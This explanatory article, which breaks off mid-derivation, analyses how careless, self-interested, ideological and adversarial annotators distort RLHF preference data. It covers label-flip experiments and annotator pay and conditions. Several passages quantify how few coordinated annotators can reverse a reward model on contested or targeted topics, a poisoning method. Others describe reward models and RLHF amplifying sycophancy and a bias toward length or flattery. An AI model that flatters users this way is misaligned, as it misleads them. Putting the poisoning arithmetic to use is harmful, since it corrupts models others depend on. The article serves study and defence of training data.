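# Careless, Self-Interested, Ideological and Adversarial Annotators: Four Sources of Distorted Feedback in AI Training

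## How do paid human judgments train AI, and what are the four motives for distorting them?

Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT train their models partly on judgments they buy from annotators, people who compare, rate, correct or write text. Developers buy these judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Annotators' preferences serve as a substitute for that formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The substitute works only if annotators report what they think, and some don't. An annotator may want to save effort, get paid without doing the task, push the model towards certain values, or damage the model.

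### From one click to a trained model

In an invented example, an annotator asks a model how to get red wine out of a wool rug and gets two answers. Answer A recommends cold water and a little dish soap. Answer B is longer and better written, but it recommends bleach, which ruins wool. The annotator clicks A. This is called a preference comparison. Meta collected its data in much the same way for the model described in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, then chose between two of the model's responses using criteria for helpfulness and safety.

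Some developers ask annotators for more detailed ratings than a single click. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), they often then reduce these ratings to pairs, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. This discards information about how much better one answer was than the other.

From many thousands of such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second AI model that reads a question and an answer and returns one number, the score. The usual assumption, set out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking things that meet in pairs. It turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers A:

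P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores A and B equally, it gives each a 50% probability of being clicked. If A scores 2 points higher, its probability is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the clicks that annotators actually made. Each click shifts the score gap in proportion to one minus the probability the reward model had given it, so unlikely clicks have more effect. When A is already at 88%, another click on A widens the gap with a weight of 0.12 and a click on B narrows it with a weight of 0.88, so one wrong click on an easy pair cancels about seven right ones.

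In the last stage, the chatbot writes new answers to a large number of questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model scores the new answers, no annotator needs to read them, and the click about the rug also affects answers about silk scarves and anything else the reward model treats as similar. One round of clicks isn't enough, because as the chatbot changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become less accurate. Meta's researchers therefore gathered new comparisons with the latest version of Llama 2-Chat before each round of tuning.

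Annotators do several other jobs besides comparing two answers:

- **Rating real chats.** In a project at OpenAI that Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, uncovered, hundreds of annotators read actual ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what each user wanted, and then rate and critique a set of answers. The scale runs from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*.
- **Writing model answers.** The annotator writes what an ideal chatbot would reply, and the model learns to imitate it.
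- **Correcting reasoning.** On Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, a mathematics student whom the essayist circe describes in *Training large language models on my loved ones’ data* posed problems to a model, marked the first faulty line of its working and supplied the right step. The model then tried again from there, and it usually took three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.
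- **Writing rubrics.** A rubric is a checklist by which a developer later scores many answers to the same question.

Rubrics have become a large business because a computer can check whether a program runs but can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement in the same way. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes an annotator identified as Katya, who worked with several hundred others writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. Each task took hours. A mistake in a rubric can spread further than one in a comparison because the developer applies the rubric repeatedly.

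### Who hires the annotators, and how they pay

Developers buy much of this work from annotation vendors, companies that recruit annotators and sell what they produce. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for the Dutch research group SOMO and based on public sources, counts at least 30 vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon alone appears to use 18. Almost 500 companies compete in the overall market. Some vendors are outsourcing firms with staff and offices, such as Sama, which supplied Meta with annotators in Nairobi until April 2026. Others, such as Mercor and Scale AI, run online platforms where many independent contractors take on projects or single tasks.

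Several companies may stand between an AI developer and its annotators. Google buys ratings from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that hires some annotators itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Mercor supplies annotators to OpenAI, and a recruiter named Crossing Hurdles has found people for the ChatGPT work, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

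This affects the honesty of the answers in two ways. First, the developer needs a true judgment, but the vendor decides whether the annotator gets paid, and it can judge only by what it can check. Second, many annotators don't know whose model they are training. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports that projects on several platforms carry nicknames and that annotators must sign confidentiality agreements. That secrecy makes it harder to influence or harm one particular company's model on purpose, though the annotators on Project Lily could plainly see that they were reading ChatGPT conversations.

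Nobody has a reliable count of the workforce. AWU-CWA and TechEquity put the number behind the large general-purpose models at "likely tens of thousands" and say that public data do not allow an exact figure. The vendors' own numbers go much higher. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to a magazine feature excerpted by the research blog beSpacific. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish business report from Dagens PS, says that Mercor's chief executive puts its whole network at over 100,000 and that Surge AI, another vendor, counts its gig workers in the hundreds of thousands. These figures should not be added together, because a person can register with several vendors and work for none of them this month. An internal document obtained by Cox (2026), in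 *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, puts some of OpenAI's projects at more than ten thousand annotators.

Pay comes in three main forms, and each makes a different shortcut worthwhile.

Under pay per task, annotators earn a fixed sum for each item, and many platforms pay only if the client accepts the work. Dias found that Brazilians who classified posts for Meta through the vendor Appen earned about $0.10 a post and had to classify 40 posts an hour, or one every 90 seconds. They were owed $3.50 for a completed hour but often never received it. Outlier paid its mathematicians nothing for a problem if the model solved it quickly, because the platform then judged the problem too easy, so they could work for an hour and earn nothing.

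Pay per hour removes the reward for speed, at least on paper. Vendors police the hours with software: Mercor's annotators must install a time tracker, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Rates vary enormously. The 160 American annotators whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed in 2025 reported a median of $15 an hour. Mercor's own compilation, which Dagens PS cites, gives $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. (Some staff at outsourcing firms draw a monthly salary instead. One annotator at Sama earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings, about $230, before tax, as Arends (2026), in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, reports.)

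But hourly pay very often comes with a cap on paid time, which brings back the pressure to work fast. An annotator at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they were paid for at most five minutes per video they reviewed, however long the video ran. On some Outlier projects, a task that exceeded its time limit expired, and the annotator lost all pay for it. An annotator interviewed in bianet's *Humans in the machine* said a client sharply cut the time per task mid-project and withheld pay for overruns, while the number of people on the project tripled. Her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks.

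Unpaid waiting lowers the effective wage further. Two thirds of the American sample spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. The sample was recruited through social media and worker networks, so it may overrepresent people with complaints. But an earlier study of platform workers in the Global South, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, also found that about 34% of their time on the platform was unpaid.

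### Four motives, and two things that are not motives

What separates the four kinds of distortion is what the annotator wants.

A **careless annotator** wants to save effort. Given the two answers about the rug, they click one without reading both and don't try to hide it.

A **self-interested annotator** wants to get paid or keep the job, and works to pass the checks instead of doing the task. They might pick the longer of two answers because reviewers seem to like long answers, or paste both into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Vendors do remove people for using a chatbot this way.

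An **ideological annotator** deliberately misreports their judgments to give a model certain values. For example, when comparing answers about whether rent control works, they might mark down the one they privately find more accurate because it helps the side they oppose. Annotators who openly apply their own values when the task asks for an opinion don't fit this definition, because they aren't misreporting, and they may not be doing anything wrong.

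An **adversarial annotator** wants to harm the model or its owner. This person reads both answers carefully, sees that bleach would ruin the rug, and clicks B for that reason.

Someone who sincerely believes that bleach is safe on wool also clicks B. That is an honest error, and the vendor is often partly to blame for it. Only 13% of the annotators in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said they never got tasks they lacked the training for. One fact-checker in Florida, who sees the instructions, guessed that 75% of all poor or unusable work comes from poor instructions. This is only one person's guess, but it is a reason not to treat bad data as evidence of bad faith.

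Annotators can also disagree honestly. If the only difference were that A was brief and B was thorough, two attentive annotators could choose differently and neither would be wrong. Vendors do not always allow for this. A former Outlier annotator told the same researchers that the projects were subjective but that managers liked to call them objective. The annotator, a business specialist, also described losing marks to a reviewer who was not one. RLHF has a similar problem because it fits one reward model to everyone's choices, which presumes that a single score can represent many people's preferences.

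### A two-question test

The click on B looks the same in the data whatever the annotator's motive. To tell the motives apart, we have to ask what would make the behaviour stop, and this reference proposes the following test for doing so. The test excludes annotators who gave the task a fair try and reported what they think, even if they were mistaken or disagreed with others.

The first question, about money, is whether the behaviour would stop if the annotator kept their pay and their place on the project whatever they answered. The second, about influence, is whether it would stop if the annotator knew the developer would throw the answer away.

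| Motive | What the annotator wants | Would guaranteed pay stop it? | Would having no influence on the model stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Less effort | No | No |
| Self-interested | Pay, or continued work | Yes | No |
| Ideological | A model with certain values | No | Yes |
| Adversarial | Damage to the model or its owner | No | Yes |

*Careless.* Guaranteed pay gives a bored annotator no reason to read more closely, and may well give them a reason to read less. They also don't care where the answer goes. Some annotators, however, skim only because they would lose money by reading carefully under the piece rate or time cap. Guaranteed pay would stop that. They still count as careless under the definition, since they conceal nothing, but when the answer to the first question is yes, the vendor should look at its pay scheme before it looks for better people.

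Self-interested annotators try to fool the checks on their work because those checks decide their income. If the checks did not affect pay, these annotators would have no reason to fool them, though they might become careless instead. They are not trying to influence the model, and would cheat just as readily on a practice batch if it counted towards pay.

*Ideological.* A secure wage changes nothing for someone who is after the model's values. Take away the influence, and misreporting has no point.

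*Adversarial.* The test usually gives the same results for adversarial and ideological annotators, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. They differ in what they hope for: the ideological annotator wants a capable model that shares their views, while the adversarial one wants a worse model or a poorer owner. Two kinds of adversarial annotator don't fit the pattern in the table. One who sabotages the work in revenge for withheld wages might stop if the pay were secure. One who wants to waste the developer's money could continue even if their judgments were discarded, because the developer would still be paying for them.

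The test works better on acts than on people, since one person can have several motives. One of the anonymous annotators Cox spoke to had trained models for various AI companies and described both choosing at random without looking at the results and deliberately choosing the worst output to sabotage the training. The deliberate choices are adversarial. The random ones look careless, though they would also count as adversarial if the annotator meant the noise to do harm. The annotator doubted that any of it made much difference with hundreds of others rating too. That doubt may help explain why the annotator sometimes chose at random, since finding the worst output takes the effort of reading them all.

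## What does each motive do to the data and to the trained model?

The harm done by wrong labels depends less on their number than on whether they are biased in the same direction and fall on the same questions. Annotators who answer at random weaken the preferences a reward model learns, while a smaller group that consistently favors one kind of answer can reverse them. The four motives tend to produce different patterns of error, but the patterns overlap, and a lazy annotator with a fixed habit can do the same damage as an ideological one.

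### From shares of clicks to score gaps

Distorted labels are easiest to follow with the Bradley-Terry formula turned round, so that it goes from the share of clicks to the score gap. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, give this form:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) )

The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose A. If 80% choose A, the odds are 4 to 1 and the gap is 1.39. At 55% the gap is 0.20, and at 50% it is zero. A reward model with enough data learns the gap that matches the share of people's choices that go to A, so anything that changes that share also changes the scores.

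Suppose 100 annotators each label 100 different comparisons, producing a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with one label each. The vendor shuffles which answer appears on the left of the screen. Let A be the answer that most honest annotators prefer, and p the share of them who prefer it. When p is 0.8, 20% of honest annotators prefer the other answer. A single label can't reveal that split, but the reward model pools comparisons it treats as similar, and their combined labels reflect it.

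### Random answers weaken a preference

Some careless annotators click without reading. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, include in their model of effort an annotator who either judges a comparison honestly or flips a coin. If a share e of the labels come from coin flips, A collects p of the honest labels and half of the others:

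share for A = (1 − e)p + e/2

If a fraction e of annotators answer at random and the rest choose A with probability p, A's expected share of the labels is (1 − e)p + e/2. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.3, that is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. So if 30 of the 100 annotators answer at random, A gets about 7,100 labels instead of 8,000, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90 but still favours A. The formula can also be written as 1/2 + (1 − e)(p − 1/2), which shows that random answering shrinks A's lead over an even split but eliminates it only when every annotator answers at random.

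The developer loses precision. If 30% of answers are random, the lead on a close question shrinks to 0.7 of its size, so measuring it equally well takes about twice as many labels (1/0.7²). On topics with few comparisons, the less preferred option can also win by chance. If a topic has 100 comparisons and honest annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time, B wins the count about 13% of the time when everyone is honest and about 21% of the time when 30% of answers are random.

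An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer does the same harm as one who flips a coin, because the vendor has shuffled the positions so that each answer appears on the left half the time.

### Answers that lean one way can reverse it

Suppose instead that a share d of the annotators always choose B, perhaps because B expresses the view they want the model to adopt. A now gets only its honest labels:

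share for A = (1 − d)p

This falls below one half once d exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). At p = 0.8 the threshold is 37.5%, so 38 of the 100 annotators would have to take part. At p = 0.55 it is about 9%, so ten would be enough. Steering takes the fewest annotators on contested questions, where honest people split almost evenly, and those may well be the questions ideological annotators care about most.

Real preference data contain many contested comparisons. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset released by Anthropic, and agreed with the existing labels only 56% of the time. Anthropic's researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. If every comparison were equally contested, those rates would imply a p of about 0.67 to 0.75 and a steering threshold of 26% to 34%. Comparisons surely vary in how contested they are, so some must be much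 easier to steer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of noisy labels at 39% in HH-RLHF and under 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset, and notes that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Such figures include both errors and honest disagreement.

### Lazy work can follow the same formula

The second formula can apply even if no annotator wants B to win. Suppose 30 of the annotators save time by always picking the longer answer. When the longer answer is worse, all 30 choose B, and A's share is (1 − d)p, the same as if they were steering. When the longer answer is better, all 30 choose A and exaggerate its lead.

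| What 30 of the 100 annotators do | A's share when honest annotators split 80–20 | A's share when honest annotators split 55–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 80% | 55% |
| Answer at random | 71% | 53.5% |
| Always choose B | 56% | 38.5% |
| Always choose the longer answer, and it is B | 56% | 38.5% |
| Always choose the longer answer, and it is A | 86% | 68.5% |

Suppose A, the better answer, is also the longer one in half of the 80–20 comparisons. The shortcut then gives A 86% of the labels when it is longer and 56% when it is shorter, which averages 71%, the same as with 30 coin-flippers. A vendor that tracks only overall agreement would see no difference between the two groups. The reward models would differ considerably, because the shortcut consistently favors longer answers and a model trained on those labels learns to do the same. On the 55–45 questions, a worse answer wins if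 it is longer.

Buying more labels doesn't solve this, because majority voting strengthens whichever side is already ahead. If the developer takes the majority of three labels per comparison, A's chance of winning a 55–45 comparison rises from 53.5% to about 55% with coin-flippers in the pool. With length-pickers, on comparisons where the longer answer is worse, A's chance falls from 38.5% to about 33%. Voting also hides how close the vote was. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* that standard training treats a 3-to-2 vote the same as a 5-to-0 vote.

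According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), annotators' errors average out if they are independent and centred on the true preference. A lasting shift in one direction survives averaging even when annotators err independently, and correlation between annotators reduces the number of labels that carry separate information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful working conditions cause such shifts across whole groups of annotators, but they have not yet tested this hypothesis.

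Self-interested annotators are especially likely to make correlated errors because they are all trying to pass the same checks. Those who pick long answers to please reviewers bias the data in the same direction, and those who rely on the same chatbot copy the same mistakes.

### A hundred labels can cover a whole topic

An ideological annotator needs to distort only the comparisons that bear on their cause. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 comparisons (1%) concern one vaccine, honest annotators split 80–20 on them, and someone reverses all 100 labels. If the other questions also split 80–20, A's overall share falls from 80% to 79.4%, too little to notice. On the vaccine comparisons, A's share falls from 80% to 20%, and the score gap goes from +1.39 to −1.39.

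Whether one person could do this depends on how the vendor assigns work. If it assigns comparisons at random, each annotator sees about one of the hundred, so ten annotators acting together control about ten labels. That can just reverse the majority on a topic split 55–45, but not on one split 80–20. If the vendor sends all the vaccine questions to one medical specialist, that person labels the entire topic as part of their normal work, and with one label per comparison, nobody else checks their answers. A reversal of all 100 labels is still the worst case, because the reward model also learns from similar comparisons about other vaccines.

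Adversarial annotators can also concentrate their reversed labels on particular topics, as deliberate poisoning attacks do. Reversing labels evenly across all topics has much less effect, because A stays ahead until more than half of all the labels are reversed.

### Experiments with random errors

Researchers usually simulate bad labels by taking a random share of the comparisons and swapping the chosen and rejected answers. A swap always contradicts the original label, while a random answer contradicts it only half the time. Swapping 15% of the labels therefore has the same effect as answering 30% of the comparisons at random, so a training method that tolerates a given rate of swaps can tolerate twice that rate of random answering.

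Shen and colleagues swapped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of labels swapped, the equivalent of answering 60% of comparisons at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. As the first formula implies, their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50% instead of reversing. Accuracy held up because it measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much.

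Wu measured the gap itself in two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, using the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. The smaller model's average gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. For an 80–20 question, the formula predicts 22%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, a drop that few quality audits would catch.

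Wu then tested how a damaged reward model affects the answers a user would get. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, the damaged reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored that answer. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped. With 50% swapped, it did no better than choosing an answer at random. The damaged model's top scores still rose as it got more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would think the selection was working.

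In an earlier experiment, described in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how labelling errors affect the trained model. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to hold conversations. They treated a much larger reward model's preferences as correct, which let them set the error rate anywhere from 5% to 50%. Even at 45%, the trained model beat its untrained version more than half the time. Ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Completely random labels left the model slightly worse than no training at all.

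Gao and colleagues also compared three types of error and concluded that the harm depends on the error rate, not the type. One type swapped labels at random, one made errors more likely when two answers were close in quality, and one added random mistakes to the scores behind the labels. None favoured long answers, agreeable answers or one side of an argument. The finding is good evidence that undirected errors of different kinds do similar harm, but it doesn't contradict the claim that direction matters, because the study didn't test directed errors.

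A reward model's rankings may also contradict some of the labels it trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and other datasets, and found that it still ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. A separate AI model labeled the same pairs. It agreed with the humans on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked in line with the human label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those it had ranked against the human label both times. The rest of the data may have outweighed scattered wrong labels, but the two AI models may instead share a bias that the human annotators lack. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

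Random errors can also leave a reward model with a bias that none of the annotators has. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of labels swapped. A reward model trained on pure noise still tended to rank longer answers higher. When labels carry less information about quality, the model seems to rely more on superficial features.

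### Experiments with errors that depend on the answers

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares random and directed errors most directly. Cho, Kim and Kim trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They swapped labels at random in one version of the data, and in the other they chose which labels to swap by answer length, so that the model would learn to prefer shorter answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50.

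| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| According to length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

Directed swaps at a 10% rate did more damage than random swaps at 40%. The scores fluctuate, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the difference at 10% is more than ten points. Cho and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO, a variant built to tolerate noisy labels, and its protection against random errors did not carry over to directed ones. It scored 58.8 with 40% random swaps but 44.9 with 40% length-based swaps, which is worse than guessing and means that it had learned the wrong rule.

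The effect of errors also depends on which questions they fall on. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, once on the pairs with the clearest winner and once on the closest pairs. In the smaller reward model, errors on clear pairs changed the verdict on 23% of test pairs, about as many as random swaps at the same rate. Errors on close pairs changed 40%, nearly as many as replacing every label with a coin flip. This fits the second formula, where results are easiest to change on contested questions. It is also a problem for ordinary annotation, because tired or hurried people are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which also made the chance of an error depend on the pair, reports sharp falls in accuracy, with ordinary DPO among the most sensitive methods.

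Some systematic errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on a seven-point scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Shifting every label by one step barely affected accuracy, which was 0.84 with clean labels and between 0.81 and 0.85 with shifted ones. The training method also learned where the boundaries between the steps lay, so it could adjust for the shift. Annotators who are all a little too generous may do no damage if the method can learn how generous they are. Errors become dangerous when they depend on a feature of the answers, such as length or political slant, because the reward model can then learn to reward that feature.

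Commercial-scale data contain such patterns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which many leading open reward models train on. When only one of the two answers contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. When that feature was a list, reward models and chatbots used as judges preferred the version with the list 89.5% of the time. Across five features (lists, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness), their verdicts conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

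That doesn't show that the annotators were lazy. People may just like lists, and lists were the feature on which the reward models came closest to human taste. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, come closer to identifying errors. They built a detector for labels that favour length or flattery over quality, ran it on Anthropic's original data, and asked people to check 100 of the labels it flagged. The checkers judged 47 of them wrong. The detector had picked out suspicious labels, so this result can't be used to estimate the error rate in the whole dataset, but it does suggest that some real labels follow a shortcut.

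### Training amplifies whatever lead is left

In the last stage of RLHF, the developer trains the chatbot towards high-scoring answers while holding it near its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard result for where this training ends up. For two answers to the same question, it amounts to:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β × score gap)

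Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give A or B to a 55–45 question, and β is 5. With honest labels, it ends up giving A 73% of the time. With 30 coin-flippers among the 100 annotators, it gives A 67% of the time. With 30 length-pickers, when B is the longer answer, it gives A only 9% of the time, because training amplifies the labels' moderate tilt towards B. Thirty annotators who deliberately chose B would produce the same result.

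Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of this effect on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They wrote prompts in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The annotators behind such scores may have acted in good faith, since people can sincerely prefer an answer that is kind to the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites similar findings for length, where RLHF turned a slight skew in the data into a much larger one.

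This is why the direction and correlation of errors matter more than their number. A developer whose annotators flip coins can compensate by buying more labels or training harder. If β doubles to 10, the chatbot trained on the coin-flippers' labels gives the better answer 80% of the time, up from 67%, while the one trained on the length-pickers' labels gives it less than 1% of the time, down from 9%.

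## Why do annotators work carelessly, and what reduces it?

Most of the pressure to work carelessly comes from buyers and vendors, and it tends to affect a whole project at once. Annotators may then all take the same shortcut, which does more harm than scattered mistakes. The usual statistical remedies, such as majority votes and estimates of each annotator's accuracy, work poorly against a shared shortcut, though they correct scattered mistakes well.

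### Time limits, unpaid overruns and unclear instructions

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American annotators between April and July 2025, and 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. More than half of those said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week. A skipped task produces no bad label, so these figures measure time pressure, not carelessness. But annotators can't always skip. One former Outlier annotator described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback.

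Losing pay for running over time adds to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 annotators on four continents and interviewed over 50 of them. At Outlier, the rate drops once a task passes its first time limit, and some expired tasks pay nothing. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the software had flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other, and stood to earn nothing for the task. Just before such a deadline, annotators have a reason to submit a sloppy answer that might get through and earn the fee, because they get nothing for careful work they haven't finished.

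The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for *You Could Be Next*, which a Chinese site reposted as *你可能會是下個目標* (2026). Nearly all those who had worked for Mercor said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. One retail expert's target time fell from eight hours a task to five, then to three and a half. People in the industry told Dzieza that this happens because the developer tries out a first batch of data and then asks for something slightly different. The new instructions make each task longer, so the price the vendor quoted is now too low, and the vendor either cuts pay or tells people to speed up.

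Not all annotators respond to time targets by doing worse work. Chris, a former television writer, switched off the time tracker while he read instructions and worked unpaid whenever he exceeded the target.

Many annotators also don't know what counts as good work. Only 14% of the AWU-CWA and TechEquity sample said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A GlobalLogic annotator in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidance that didn't cover the range of AI answers that came up. On the project that bianet described, team leads rarely answered questions about changed guidelines, and some put "No DMs!" on their profiles. Google used to encourage its raters to skip specialised material they weren't qualified to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. Raters who submit half-informed ratings may therefore be following instructions.

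Fatigue and repetition are easier to measure. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around faces in photographs. Accuracy fell as annotators completed more photographs and as the number of faces in a photograph rose. Annotators also spent less time on each face in crowded photographs.

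Some causes lie with the annotators. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports researcher Ter Hoeven's survey of more than 5,000 people who do data work through platforms. She classed 73% as "explorers", who often do the work temporarily or sporadically, some of them as a pastime like a phone game. In a survey of American annotators for Scale AI, Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) found that 94% came for the income and 91% for the flexibility, and that 94% had other professional or academic commitments. Someone fitting the work around another job has a reason to get through it quickly. But neither survey measured whether such people work less carefully, and they may be less tired than someone in the tenth hour of a shift.

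The buyer and the vendor set a task's time limit, the pay after it expires, and the instructions, while the annotator decides whether to read carefully when there is time. Responsibility for fatigue is harder to assign. Annotators choose to stay up for tasks, but only because vendors release the work without warning and others will take it if they don't.

Vendors dispute parts of this account. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time job. In a reply quoted by Longreads, the company said it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Another spokeswoman said the time tracker helps Mercor make sure contractors aren't cutting corners, according to Futurism. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions. Scale AI and other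 defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. As of 17 November the judge had not ruled on final approval, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). None of these replies addresses whether the time limits allow careful work.

### How common is careless work?

People who run paid online surveys often use attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them will get right. The failure rate on these checks is a poor estimate of how often annotators are careless in preference comparisons. Reading one survey question takes seconds, but reading two long answers can take minutes, so a person who passes the check may still skim the comparison. However, a vendor can test annotators before hiring them and reject the worst, which should make carelessness less common.

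The evidence from annotation itself is indirect. Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded anyone who had done more than five photographs with an average score below 25 out of 100, treating them as obvious spammers. They excluded only three people across all versions of the experiment. But all participants had already qualified for this kind of task, so the figure suggests only that blatant carelessness is rare after screening. Milder carelessness remained, since accuracy in the same pool fell as the task required more effort and as workers repeated it.

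Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These figures don't measure how often annotators were inattentive, because people with no settled preference can read carefully and still answer inconsistently.

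### Repeated labels and majority votes

The simplest remedy is to have several people label each comparison and take the majority's answer. How well this works depends on how often each person picks the answer that most careful readers would pick.

An annotator who reads only one comparison in four, judges 90% of those correctly, and guesses at random on the rest has an overall accuracy of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%. If such annotators make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them, but its accuracy rises slowly as annotators are added.

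| Labels per comparison | Majority is right if each annotator is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% |
| 11 | 75% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99.9% |

Twenty-five of these inattentive annotators together do worse than one of them would after reading everything. A buyer who saves money by setting a short time limit can easily spend more than the savings on extra labels.

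### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A majority vote also counts the careful and the careless equally. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's accuracy and the true labels together, with no answer key. Huang and colleagues use a version of it for preference comparisons. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Take a first guess at the right answer to every comparison, for example the majority's choice.
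2. Check each annotator's answers against those guesses to estimate how accurate that annotator is.
3. Work out the guesses again, giving more influence to the annotators who came out as accurate. Each guess is now a probability, such as an 80% chance that A is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method can work because accurate people agree with each other more than inaccurate people do. If two annotators are right with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and their errors are independent, then on a choice between two answers they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

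chance of agreement = q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

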